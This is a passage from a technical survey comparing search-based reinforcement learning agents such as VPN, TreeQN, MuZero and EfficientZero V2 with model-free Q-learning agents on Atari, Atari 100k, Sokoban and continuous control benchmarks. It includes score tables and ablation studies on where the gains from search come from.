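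The comparison slightly favours VPN, because its outcome module also learned from a million steps of random play. The gain from depth includes the effect of different training as well as the search before each move, because the depth-five network trained on five-step predictions and took its value targets from a five-step search.

On the random mazes, the shortest-path solver's score is no longer an upper limit. The solver scored 7.64 on the standard mazes, less than DQN, because it plans routes as if the goals stayed still. Nobody calculated the best possible score for this version, so it is unclear how far VPN fell short of it. With fewer goals, VPN at depth five did no better than the greedy rule (4.45 against 4.48).

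The observation-prediction model matched VPN when nothing was random, although VPN usually learned faster. On the standard random mazes, it did worse than even the greedy rule, because its single predicted grid averages over the possible ones. This is good evidence against deterministic observation models in random environments, but Oh and colleagues did not test stochastic ones. The observations were also very simple grids of only 300 binary numbers. A NIPS reviewer of the paper argued that such comparisons between observations and abstract states may depend on the implementation.

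### Searching deeper than in training

Oh and colleagues measured the effect of search alone by keeping trained networks fixed and varying the planning depth from one to ten on the deterministic mazes. Networks trained with more than two prediction steps scored higher when they searched deeper than they had in training. One network, trained on ten-step predictions but with a search depth of only five, did best at depth ten, the deepest tested.

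This result was not guaranteed, because the model is not trained on predictions beyond the unroll length. But Collect suits deep search, since its rules are simple and the same everywhere in the maze, and VPN's averaged backup reduces the effect of a bad prediction at the last step. The NIPS reviewer noted that an intermediate, usually small, depth performed best in this test. That is consistent with the result, since a network's best depth can exceed its training depth and still be well below ten.

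Decisions at depth one became worse as the training depth increased. Oh and colleagues conclude that VPN can become better at long-term planning while becoming worse at short-term planning. This is plausibly because only one of the five value terms in a depth-five network's loss trains the one-step prediction, and the same weights produce all five predictions. Comparing a single network at depths one and five would therefore exaggerate the benefit of search. The depth-one VPN in the first table is a fairer reference because it was trained at the depth it used.

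### Box pushing

Farquhar and colleagues tested TreeQN on a puzzle inspired by Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes to target squares. Each level places the agent, 12 boxes, 5 goals and 6 obstacles at random in the middle of an 8 by 8 grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a goal and loses 0.2 whenever it or a box moves onto an obstacle. It also loses 0.01 per step and 0.1 for pushing a box off the grid or into another box. If the agent steps off the grid, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. Otherwise, an episode lasts up to 75 steps. A bad push can leave a box where the agent can no longer move it to a goal, so a mistake may not affect the score until several moves later.

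With n-step Q-learning, TreeQN clearly beat DQN at every depth, and the improvement was already large at depth one. Trees of depth two and three learned faster and reached higher final scores than trees of depth one, so both architecture and depth helped, as in Collect.

The results were different for ATreeC, the actor-critic version. An actor-critic agent trains a policy, which outputs action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates values that help to judge the policy's actions. In ATreeC, a softmax turns the tree's Q-values into the policy's action probabilities. ATreeC scored well above both TreeQN and its baseline, A2C, which uses the same learning method without a tree, but tree depths of one, two and three performed about equally well.

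Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons. The scores were close to the maximum for this task, which left little room for deeper trees to help. The critic was a single linear layer outside the tree, and its quality limited what the policy could learn. They attribute ATreeC's lead over TreeQN to how the agents act when two moves look equally good. TreeQN and DQN sometimes moved back and forth between neighbouring squares, while ATreeC chose at random and moved on.

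In the later paper *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), a recurrent network with no built-in tree or explicit search outperformed ATreeC on Sokoban. It solved about 80 per cent of levels after 200 million steps, compared with about 50 per cent for the best feedforward ResNet.

### VPN on Atari and the objections to it

Oh and colleagues also tested VPN on nine Atari games, searching three steps ahead and repeating one action for ten frames at each step. They doubled the size of DQN's fully connected layer so that both networks had about the same number of weights. VPN scored higher than DQN on seven of the nine games, by 15 to 91 per cent. It scored 21 per cent lower on *Alien* and 4 per cent lower on *Ms. Pac-Man*.

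In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, VPN gave the highest value to a sequence of actions that destroyed an enemy and the lowest to one in which the submarine was hit. When oxygen was running out, it gave a higher value to moving up to refill the tank than to moving down to attack. These examples show that the model had learned some consequences of actions, but they do not show that the search caused the higher scores. Oh and colleagues name two other possible causes. Predicting rewards and values several steps ahead may give the network a better representation of the screen, and the search may produce better training targets. Testing a depth-one VPN would have helped separate these explanations, but Oh and colleagues report no Atari results for one.

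Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on the same nine games, with the same frame-skip of 10. Their table includes Oh and colleagues' published scores. DQN-Wide and DQN-Deep are larger versions of Farquhar and colleagues' own n-step DQN.

| Game | DQN (Oh) | VPN | n-step DQN | DQN-Wide | DQN-Deep | TreeQN, depth 1 | TreeQN, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 1,804 | 1,429 | 1,969 | 2,187 | 1,906 | 2,321 | 2,497 |
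| *Amidar* | 535 | 641 | 1,033 | 1,074 | 825 | 1,030 | 1,170 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 41,658 | 54,119 | 71,623 | 91,380 | 53,101 | 107,983 | 104,932 |
| *Enduro* | 326 | 382 | 625 | 682 | 745 | 800 | 825 |
| *Frostbite* | 3,058 | 3,811 | 3,968 | 3,493 | 493 | 2,254 | 581 |
| *Krull* | 12,438 | 15,930 | 7,860 | 6,603 | 8,605 | 10,836 | 11,035 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2,804 | 2,689 | 2,774 | 3,061 | 2,410 | 3,030 | 3,277 |
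| *Q\*bert* | 12,592 | 14,517 | 14,468 | 15,794 | 15,094 | 15,688 | 15,970 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,951 | 5,628 | 3,465 | 3,909 | 3,575 | 9,302 | 8,241 |

Farquhar and colleagues object that VPN's scores are averages over the best five of an unspecified number of runs, whereas theirs are averages over exactly five. If the scores of ten runs follow a normal distribution, the best five average about 0.74 standard deviations more than all ten. Oh and colleagues selected their DQN runs in the same way, so their own comparison is less affected, but the selection still favours the method with more variable results.

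Despite this advantage, VPN scored lower than Farquhar and colleagues' n-step DQN on six of the nine games. On *Frostbite* and *Ms. Pac-Man* the gap was only 3 to 4 per cent. VPN still scored clearly higher on *Krull* and *Seaquest*, and the two were almost equal on *Q\*bert*.

The two DQN columns also differ. The later DQN scored 72 per cent higher on *Crazy Climber* and more than 90 per cent higher on *Amidar* and *Enduro*, but 37 per cent lower on *Krull*. The two groups used different optimisers, return lengths and network layers, and on several games these choices changed the score more than adding a three-step search did.

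### TreeQN on Atari and its controls

TreeQN beat VPN on seven games at either depth. Compared with n-step DQN, a tree of depth one raised the score by a median of 18 per cent. A second level added a median of only 2 per cent, raising the score on six games and lowering it on three. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that Atari's dynamics are harder to learn than those of box pushing, and that larger abstract states (512 numbers instead of 128) make deeper trees harder to train.

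The two larger DQNs test whether TreeQN's gain comes simply from more weights and computation. DQN-Wide doubles the abstract state to 1,024 numbers. DQN-Deep adds two layers that share their weights, which makes it similar to a TreeQN with a single branch and no reward prediction.

DQN-Deep did worse than the ordinary n-step DQN on five games, so extra sequential layers were not enough. DQN-Wide beat n-step DQN on seven games, as many as VPN had won against its own DQN. Winning seven of nine games is therefore weak evidence that planning helps, since a wider layer can do the same. TreeQN beat DQN-Wide on eight games at depth two, with a median improvement of 14 per cent across all nine, but on only five at depth one.

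These controls rule out size as the whole explanation, but they do not isolate the tree's effect, because TreeQN, unlike the larger DQNs, also learned to predict observed rewards. A DQN with the same reward loss and no tree would have shown how much of the gain came from that loss alone. Farquhar and colleagues also used *Seaquest* to choose the weight of the reward loss. TreeQN's lead over DQN is largest on that game, so the result may overstate its advantage.

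The results across games do not clearly show that TreeQN's gains come from looking ahead, either. Farquhar and colleagues argue that looking ahead should help in *Alien*, where a wrong turn can trap the player in a corridor. But TreeQN also beat n-step DQN by about 30 per cent on the racing game *Enduro*, which they describe as mostly reactive. On *Frostbite* and *Krull*, results varied so much between runs that five runs per agent were too few to draw conclusions.

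On some games, changing the learning method mattered as much as adding a tree. A2C, which acts without search, scored higher than TreeQN at depth two on four games, including *Q\*bert* (24,451 against 15,970), but it reached only 1,734 on *Seaquest*. ATreeC at depth one matched or beat A2C on eight games and was almost level on the ninth. Adding a second level to ATreeC's tree improved its scores on only three games.

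In 2024, Mittal and Lee tested TreeQN again, training several agents on 1,000 recorded episodes per task. In a grid navigation task, depth-two TreeQN reached the destination in 95.4 per cent of cases, compared with 94.5 per cent for a Q-network without search. The agents had trained on mazes where the central hall had two exits. When the hall had only one exit, which requires a longer plan, the rates fell to 51.8 and 47.1 per cent. An agent whose model was trained separately from its search reached 86.9 per cent by expanding ten states one at a time, which suggests that two imagined steps are too few for this task. On Procgen, TreeQN scored higher than the Q-network in 13 of 16 games, but took almost 24 hours to train, compared with four for the Q-network. A tree of depth three needed more memory than their 11-gigabyte graphics card had.

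## Comparisons at scale: board games, Atari and data-limited learning

The first comparisons with Q-learning covered nine Atari games and two small puzzles. MuZero's tests covered three board games and all 57 games of the Arcade Learning Environment, with up to 20 billion frames of play. Later researchers gave their agents far less data, often only two hours of play per game. Planning agents have usually led with both large and small amounts of data, but their lead shrank to almost nothing in 2023, and few comparisons separate the effect of planning from other differences between the agents.

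### MuZero against AlphaZero and model-free agents

Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with AlphaZero, which is given the rules, in Go, chess and shogi, using 800 simulations per move for both. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network had 16 residual blocks to AlphaZero's 20. They suggest that each application of the dynamics function builds on the computation already stored in the tree, which gives the network a deeper understanding of the position.

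AlphaZero also plans, so comparing MuZero with it tests a learned model against exact rules. The results show that learning the model did not weaken MuZero's play in these games, but they don't measure what planning adds to a Q-learning agent. The comparison included no model-free agent, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say only that such agents are far from the state of the art in chess and Go.

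On Atari, the rivals were model-free. Scores are human-normalised, with the median and mean taken over the 57 games:

| Agent | Frames of play | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 434% | 1,696% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20.0 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| IMPALA | 200 million | 192% | 958% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | – |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
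| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Its median score was only 6 per cent above that of R2D2, a Q-learning agent with a recurrent network, but it scored higher on 42 of the 57 games and used about half as many frames. MuZero Reanalyze trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was 70 per cent above that of LASER, an actor-critic agent with a replay memory.

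The bigger lead at 200 million frames fits the idea that a model helps most when data are scarce, but the table can't establish this. MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each stored frame than MuZero does, because it searches old positions again. A model-free agent can do something similar by training on its stored frames more often. The agents also differ in their networks, inputs and learning targets.

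### The same network trained by Q-learning

Schrittwieser and colleagues ran one experiment that removes several of these differences. They kept MuZero's network size and amount of training, but replaced its loss with R2D2's Q-learning objective and its separate value and policy outputs with a single Q-value output. The resulting agent did not search during training or evaluation.

On *Ms. Pac-Man*, this agent reached the same final score as R2D2, so it was a competent baseline, but it learned much more slowly than MuZero and its final score was far lower. Schrittwieser and colleagues conjecture that the policy from a tree search is a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which have high bias and high variance.

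This is the closest controlled test of MuZero against Q-learning, and it supports the method as a whole. It doesn't show which part matters, because the Q-learning agent lacked search when acting, search results as training targets, and a model trained on rewards and values several steps ahead. Any of these could explain a large part of the gap.

The test also covers only one game. *Ms. Pac-Man* is a maze game in which a wrong turn can trap the player, so the result may not carry over to games that mostly test reactions. The game doesn't automatically favour planning, though, since VPN scored slightly below DQN on it. The network was also fixed and designed for MuZero, so it may suit some learning methods better than others.

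### Learned models and replay memories

In 2019, Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns a video-prediction model of each Atari game and trains its policy only on simulated play. It played fairly well after 102,400 real steps, or about two hours of play, whereas Atari agents normally trained on hundreds of times as much. They compared it with Rainbow and concluded that planning with a learned model makes learning more data-efficient.

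Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides questioned this conclusion in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). A replay memory is a crude model that stores past steps exactly, while a network trained on those steps can only approximate them. Replay should therefore work at least as well as the network if an agent uses its model only to generate next steps from states it has already visited, and then applies an ordinary model-free update.

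They also noted that SimPLe used little real data but many more samples from its model, so a fair rival should be allowed to reuse its data heavily too. Rainbow normally updates once every four environment steps, and their data-efficient version updated once per step. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) reports that this version of Rainbow outperformed SimPLe with less experience and less computation.

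Later scores are closer. In a rerun with 100 runs per game, data-efficient Rainbow had a median of 19 per cent of the human score and a mean of 35 per cent, compared with 14 and 44 per cent for SimPLe. Rainbow scored higher on 14 of 26 games. These results undermine the claim that SimPLe's model made it more data-efficient than replay could, though Rainbow's advantage is not decisive.

The hypothesis leaves room for lookahead to help if the model is accurate enough about actions that the agent has never tried in its current state. A search needs to predict what would follow such actions, and a memory cannot provide this.

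### Two hours of play

SimPLe's data limit became a standard benchmark, Atari 100k. An agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. With the usual frame-skip of 4, this is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, about as much practice as the professional human tester had before setting the reference scores.

On *Breakout*, a good agent can score 14 times as much as the human tester, while nearly every agent scores close to zero on *Private Eye*. A few games like *Breakout* can dominate the benchmark's mean score, and the median depends on only the middle two of the 26 games. Researchers now often prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest.

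MuZero's mean score under this limit was only 56 per cent. In 2021, EfficientZero, which added a latent loss and other changes to MuZero, raised the mean to 194.5 per cent. SPR, the best agent in the same comparison that acted without search, had reached 70 per cent.

Two years later, a model-free agent caught up with EfficientZero. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presented BBF, which chooses each action with one pass through its network. BBF has a higher IQM than EfficientZero (104.5 per cent against 102.0) and a higher mean (224.7 per cent), but its median is lower (91.7 against 111.6), and it outscores the human tester on 12 games, compared with 14 for EfficientZero. EfficientZero's figures come from only three runs per game, so the difference in IQM is too small to mean much.

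BBF's gains come from a combination of changes to Q-learning:

- The network has 15 layers, and each layer is four times as wide as in the standard design.
- The agent makes eight updates per step in the environment, and resets its weights fully or partly at regular intervals so that it does not overfit to early experience.
- After each reset, the number of real rewards in the learning target falls from ten to three, while the discount rises from 0.97 to 0.997.
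- Weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits overfitting further.

The large network would have done little without the other changes. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the network of an earlier agent, SR-SPR, its performance collapsed. This slightly weakens the evidence from the *Ms. Pac-Man* test, because Q-learning may need its own adjustments before it can benefit from a large network. However, the two tests used very different amounts of data.

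BBF also needs much less hardware than EfficientZero. It trains in about 10 hours on one processor core and half of an A100 graphics card, while EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours on about 512 processor cores and four graphics cards. Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that BBF cuts computing time at least fourfold for similar performance.

The lead returned to search a year later. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, changed two main parts of EfficientZero. The first is the search, which uses Gumbel MuZero's way of choosing actions, extended to continuous ones, and needs fewer simulations. The second is the value target for old data. Instead of using an n-step return, whose rewards come from an outdated policy, EfficientZero V2 searches again from the old state with the current networks and averages the value estimates from all the simulations:

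$$\hat V(s_0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \left( \sum_{t=0}^{H(n)-1} \gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^{H(n)} \hat V(\hat s_{H(n)}) \right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulations, $H(n)$ is the depth simulation $n$ reaches, and hats mark the model's predictions. The target depends on the model's accuracy, so the agent keeps using ordinary n-step returns early in training and for recently collected data.

Wang and colleagues report a mean of 242.8 per cent and a median of 128.6 per cent for EfficientZero V2, both higher than those of EfficientZero and BBF. The 26 game scores in their table average 268 per cent, with a median of 123 per cent, so the published figures are only approximate. EfficientZero V2 leads on either set of figures. It scores higher than BBF on 16 of the 26 games and beats the human tester on 15. Three games (*Breakout*, *Demon Attack* and *Asterix*) account for almost half of its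 total, and it scores zero on *Freeway*.

The EfficientZero V2 results table has no interquartile mean (IQM), but averaging the middle half of its game scores gives about 126 per cent. The same calculation gives 104 per cent for EfficientZero and 108 per cent for BBF, a few points above their published IQMs, so the 126 per cent estimate is probably slightly too high.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

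*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art on Atari 100k. Since then, the strongest new results have come from agents that do not search when they act.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) traces some of Q-learning's errors to actions that have just earned a reward. The update raises the action's estimated value, and also raises its value on the next screen, which looks similar. The maximum in the learning target then tends to pick the same action again, which raises both values further. In the worst case, a reward of $r$ can inflate the estimate to $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times the reward when $\gamma = 0.99$. The paper's agent excludes the action just taken from the maximum whenever the reward is positive. It also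 trains several networks together and resets layers in which a few weights have grown much larger than the others.

This agent has an IQM of 107.0 per cent and a median of 104.5 per cent, both above BBF's. Its mean of 179.9 per cent is below BBF's, so it does better on typical games and worse on the few with extremely high scores. The paper's table does not include EfficientZero or EfficientZero V2.

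Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF and averaged their Q-values, both to choose actions and to compute targets. At two updates per step, instead of BBF's usual eight, this raised the IQM from 84 to 96 per cent. A single BBF network of about the same total size reached 72 per cent. The five copies took about eight times as much computation as one. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect a higher score at eight updates per step, which would put their agent above BBF's best result, but they did not test this.

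Among agents that learn to predict observations, EASimulus (*From Observations to Events*, 2026) has the best of these results. Its model also predicts which parts of the observation will change significantly. The policy learns entirely from imagined play and acts without search. The paper calls its IQM of 100.4 per cent the first superhuman IQM in model-based reinforcement learning, but EfficientZero had already reached 102.0. The paper probably overlooked this because its comparisons exclude agents that look ahead.

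The table gives scores on the 26 games as percentages of the human score. A dash means the sources give no figure. For EfficientZero V2, the second-to-last column gives the published median, and the IQM is the estimate above.

| Agent | Year | Searches when it acts | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | No | 44.3 | 14.4 | – |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 2019 | No | 35.0 | 18.9 | 18.3 |
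| MuZero | 2019 | Yes | 56.2 | 22.7 | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Yes | 194.5 | 111.6 | 102.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | No | 112.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| BBF | 2023 | No | 224.7 | 91.7 | 104.5 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | No | 145.9 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Yes | 242.8 | 128.6 | about 126 |
| Simulus | 2025 | No | 160.9 | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| EASimulus | 2026 | No | 181.8 | 77.3 | 100.4 |
| Q-learning with controlled bootstrapping | 2026 | No | 179.9 | 104.5 | 107.0 |
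| Five-network BBF, two updates per step | 2026 | No | – | – | 96 |

EfficientZero V2 therefore still appears to lead on all three measures, two and a half years after its publication. Its lead is 8 per cent over BBF on the mean and roughly 18 per cent over the best 2026 Q-learning agent on the IQM.

Small differences between rows are unreliable, because different groups often report different scores for the same agent. Published means for DreamerV3, for instance, range from 112 to 125 per cent. EfficientZero's median is 111.6 in one table and 109.0 in another because the two tables contain different scores for *Q\*bert*.

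Scores differ more within the reactive group than between the groups. Data-efficient Rainbow and BBF both use Q-learning, a replay memory and two hours of play, yet BBF's mean score is more than six times as high. In 2021, comparing a search agent with the best available Q-learning agent would have greatly overstated the benefit of search, because Q-learning still had so much room to improve.

### Learning a model without searching in it

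An agent can also learn a model without using it to act. DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences of 15 imagined steps, then acts directly from that policy. MR.Q trains its encoder to predict rewards and future abstract states, but learns values from real data by ordinary temporal-difference updates. Comparing these agents with Q-learning shows what a model can contribute without lookahead when choosing actions.

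BBF provides the clearest evidence because it learns an abstract-state model but uses it only to help train its encoder. Its network learns to predict its own abstract states several steps ahead, with a loss that Schwarzer and colleagues call extremely similar to EfficientZero's. When they removed this loss and kept everything else, performance fell substantially. Part of the apparent advantage of planning agents may therefore come from learning to predict, which a reactive agent can also do.

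*NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on adding dynamics prediction to Q-learning, compares several such agents on Atari 100k. It reports mean scores of 54 per cent for an enhanced Rainbow, 65 for SPR (Rainbow with latent prediction and image augmentation), 91 for MR.Q and 93 for its own agent. It also lists 125 for DreamerV3, a figure taken from the original DreamerV3 paper. All of these scores are far below BBF's, so none of these agents is the strongest reactive baseline.

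With more data, DreamerV3 also usually beat MR.Q. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced MR.Q, compared the two after 10 million frames. On nine games from *Alien* to *Berzerk*, DreamerV3 scored higher on seven, sometimes by a wide margin (7,319 against 3,358 on *Asterix*). MR.Q beat Rainbow on five of the nine. Neither DreamerV3 nor MR.Q searches, so DreamerV3's advantage must come from something other than search, such as its larger amount of imagined training data.

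Wang and colleagues report that EfficientZero V2 outperformed DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks across Atari and simulated robot control. They attribute part of the difference to DreamerV3's long imagined sequences, in which model errors can accumulate. They do not test this explanation experimentally, and the two agents also differ in most other respects.

### Continuous control

The other main benchmark is the DeepMind Control Suite, in which an agent moves simulated bodies such as a cheetah, a walker or a pole on a cart. Scores range from 0 to 1,000. The actions are continuous, so a planner cannot list them all. TD-MPC2 (Hansen et al., 2023) samples many short action sequences, evaluates each one using its learned model and a value estimate for the final state, and shifts its next samples towards the best ones.

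Wang and colleagues compared agents on 20 tasks with little data. The agents either received physical measurements, such as joint angles, or camera images. The mean scores were:

| Agent | Plans when it acts | Measurements (50,000 to 100,000 steps) | Images (100,000 to 200,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 552 | – |
| CURL | No | – | 437 |
| DrQ-v2 | No | – | 410 |
| DreamerV3 | No | 517 | 499 |
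| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 741 | – |
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | 723 | 726 |

With physical measurements as input, TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2 both scored at least 170 points more than the agents without planning. Their scores were almost equal, even though their planners are very different. TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 abstract states per decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicts only 32. With images as input, EfficientZero V2's mean score was 45 per cent higher than DreamerV3's. These scores come from three runs per task.

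In one comparison with more data, two agents that act without planning beat one that plans. *From Observations to Events* reports results on the ten harder tasks, again with images, after 500,000 steps. DreamerV3 averaged 606 and TD-MPC2, the agent that plans, averaged 559. DreamerV3 scored higher on seven of the ten tasks. EADream, a version of DreamerV3 that also predicts significant changes in the observation, averaged 724.

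Wang and colleagues' image tests include the same ten tasks, with 200,000 steps. EfficientZero V2 averages 553 there and DreamerV3 averages 331. DreamerV3 therefore gains about 275 points from the additional 300,000 steps, which takes it past EfficientZero V2's score at 200,000 steps. The comparison is rough because different groups ran the experiments, but it agrees with Wang and colleagues' observation that EfficientZero V2's advantage narrows as the amount of data grows.

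This seems to conflict with MuZero's success after billions of frames. But MuZero's lead over R2D2 was much smaller than MuZero Reanalyze's lead over LASER, and in both domains the planners' advantage was largest where data were most limited. TD-MPC2's weaker result may also be due more to images than to planning, since it led when given physical measurements.

### Games outside the benchmark

Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games of Atari 100k from among the easier ones, leaving out games that demand advanced exploration or a long memory. The benchmark does not use sticky actions, and their absence suits agents like EfficientZero, whose model predicts a single outcome for each action.

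Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 55 games with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. These repeats did not significantly lower its scores, but the 29 additional games were much harder for it. After two hours of play, BBF roughly matched a DQN trained on 500 times as much data, on both the original and the additional games. This is good evidence that BBF's design is not overfitted to the benchmark. The EfficientZero and EfficientZero V2 scores in the table above come from the standard 26 games, so they do not show whether the searching agents would keep their lead with sticky actions and more games.

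In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tackled ten of the hardest Atari games without planning. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns which features of the game change slowly under its control, such as the part of the map it has reached. It then learns options that increase or decrease each feature, which take it to places that random single actions would rarely reach. A Q-learning network chooses among the options and the ordinary actions.

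Wayfarer, which never simulates future steps, achieved the best results among agents that learn from a single stream of experience on these ten games, the ones that most need long-term strategy. Its largest gains were on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. This comparison excludes systems such as MuZero, which collected its 20 billion frames in 12 hours by playing many copies of a game at once.

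## Where the gain from search comes from

The Q-learning test that Schrittwieser and colleagues ran on *Ms. Pac-Man* did not show which of four candidate parts of MuZero produces its lead over reactive agents.

Search may help the trained agent choose better moves when it plays. It may also improve the training data, because an agent that searches while collecting experience plays better and reaches states that a weaker player would rarely see. The search results may be better training targets than the network's own estimates. Or the benefit may come from learning the model, since learning to predict rewards and values several steps ahead could give the network a better representation of the current state, even in an agent that never searches.

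### Removing search from one role at a time

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these causes by switching off MuZero's search in some roles and keeping it in others. The experiments used eight tasks: the Atari games *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Hero*, MiniPacman with a new maze in every episode, Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three simulated control tasks (the double pendulum Acrobot, a running cheetah and a humanoid that has to stand up).

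The table shows the five versions. A "one-step" search looks only at the states directly after the current one. A score of 0 corresponds to an untrained network and 100 to the full MuZero.

| Source of training targets | Moves during training | Moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step search | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7 |
| Full search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5 |
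| One-step search | Full search | Policy network | 66.7 |
| Full search | Full search | Policy network | 90.3 |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100 |

Search during training accounts for most of the gain. An agent that uses search for both targets and data, and then plays from its policy network alone, gets about nine tenths of the way to full MuZero. The median hides large differences between tasks, however:

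| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Both | Further gain from search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| Go, 9 by 9 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| MiniPacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
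| *Hero* | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |

Only Acrobot and Go depended heavily on search at test time. Without it, the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203, and the win rate in Go against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, fell from 72 to 40 per cent. In Sokoban, the agent solved 97 per cent of levels with search and 85 per cent without it, so it failed five times as often without search, although the loss looks small on the normalised scale.

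In Sokoban, agents that searched only to collect data and learned from one-step targets achieved nothing. The search relies on the policy and value networks, and one-step targets were presumably too weak to get their training started. In MiniPacman and *Hero*, by contrast, the best agents searched for data but learned from one-step targets, and they beat the full MuZero.

### Predicting several steps ahead

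Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model of the weakest agent in the first table to predict only one step ahead, while they trained the other agents' models to predict five. The gains of about 20 points from adding search to one role therefore include any benefit of the longer predictions.

The medians allow a rough check of whether five-step prediction helps much on its own. If it did, both agents that search for a single purpose would have that benefit, and adding their gains would count it twice. Their gains over the weakest agent are 21.8 and 20.0 points, which add up to 41.8, while the agent that searches for both purposes gained 43.6, so there is no sign of double counting. This is weak evidence, because medians over different tasks do not add up exactly, and better data and better targets may reinforce each other enough to hide the overlap.

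Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether a richer prediction task helps by adding, on five of the tasks, a loss that made the model reconstruct future observations. Learning began sooner on every task except Humanoid, but the final scores hardly changed. The exception was the Acrobot agent that used search only to compute its learning targets, which had earned no reward before and now began to earn some. Its original model had evidently been too poor to support the search.

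A better representation thus seems to speed up learning more than it raises the final score. This agrees with results after two hours of Atari play, where the reactive agent BBF performed much worse without its training loss on predicted abstract states. Hamrick and colleagues trained for far longer, which gives rewards and values time to shape the representation without such a loss.

### How much search the training needs

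Hamrick and colleagues tested what kind of search matters in training by limiting the depth of the tree to one, two, three or five steps, or leaving it unlimited, with the same number of simulations each time. All the agents played from the policy network at test time. Depth made little difference on most tasks, and a depth of two gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

A likely reason is that the benefit of lookahead accumulates over training. A two-step search improves the value estimates of the current state, the network learns them, and the next search starts from estimates that already include two steps of lookahead. In the three-cell corridor, the reward's effect on the value estimates moved back one cell per episode in the same way.

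Deeper trees still helped on some tasks. In Go, the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96, so the score almost always rose with depth. The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6 in Sokoban, Acrobot and *Ms. Pac-Man*. In MiniPacman it was −0.88, so deeper trees clearly lowered the score.

Balancing exploration inside the tree mattered even less. When Hamrick and colleagues used the pUCT score only at the root and drew all later actions from the policy network, the results changed only in Go. This simpler search needs no tree, so it is much easier to run in parallel.

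More search simulations during training improved the policy on every task up to a point, but too many made it worse on several. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent learned well with two simulations per move when it used a policy target designed for small searches.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had found something similar with the original target. They trained MuZero on *Ms. Pac-Man* with different numbers of simulations per move and tested every version with 50. Six simulations per move in training, fewer than the game's eight actions, were enough to learn an effective policy, and Gumbel MuZero later learned with fewer than six. Training MuZero with more simulations led to faster learning and much higher scores.

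### More search at test time

On the seven tasks other than Go, searching with the usual budget at test time improved the score by 7.4 percentage points over no search. This figure understates the average benefit because Go was one of the two tasks that benefited most. With 625 simulations, at least 12 times the usual budget, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the benefit of extra search depends heavily on the domain. Their Go agent, trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, kept getting stronger up to 10 seconds per move and still matched AlphaZero. Across the 57 Atari games, the mean score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, twice the number used in training, and then fell slightly. The Atari agent did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy network's choice.

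Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that longer search helps MuZero less in Atari than in Go because its learned model is less accurate in Atari. Measurements by He and colleagues support this, since MuZero's model was least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes, and a longer search tries more of those. Model error cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with an exact simulator, increasing the search budget from 25 to 625 simulations improved the median score by only about 2 points. The score in *Ms. Pac-Man* more than doubled, but the simulator contains information that the agent's four input frames do not show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

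So on most of these tasks, the policy network had already learned nearly everything that search could add. Schrittwieser and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Atari. During training, search improved on the policy network by a steady margin in *Ms. Pac-Man* and by a much larger one in Go.

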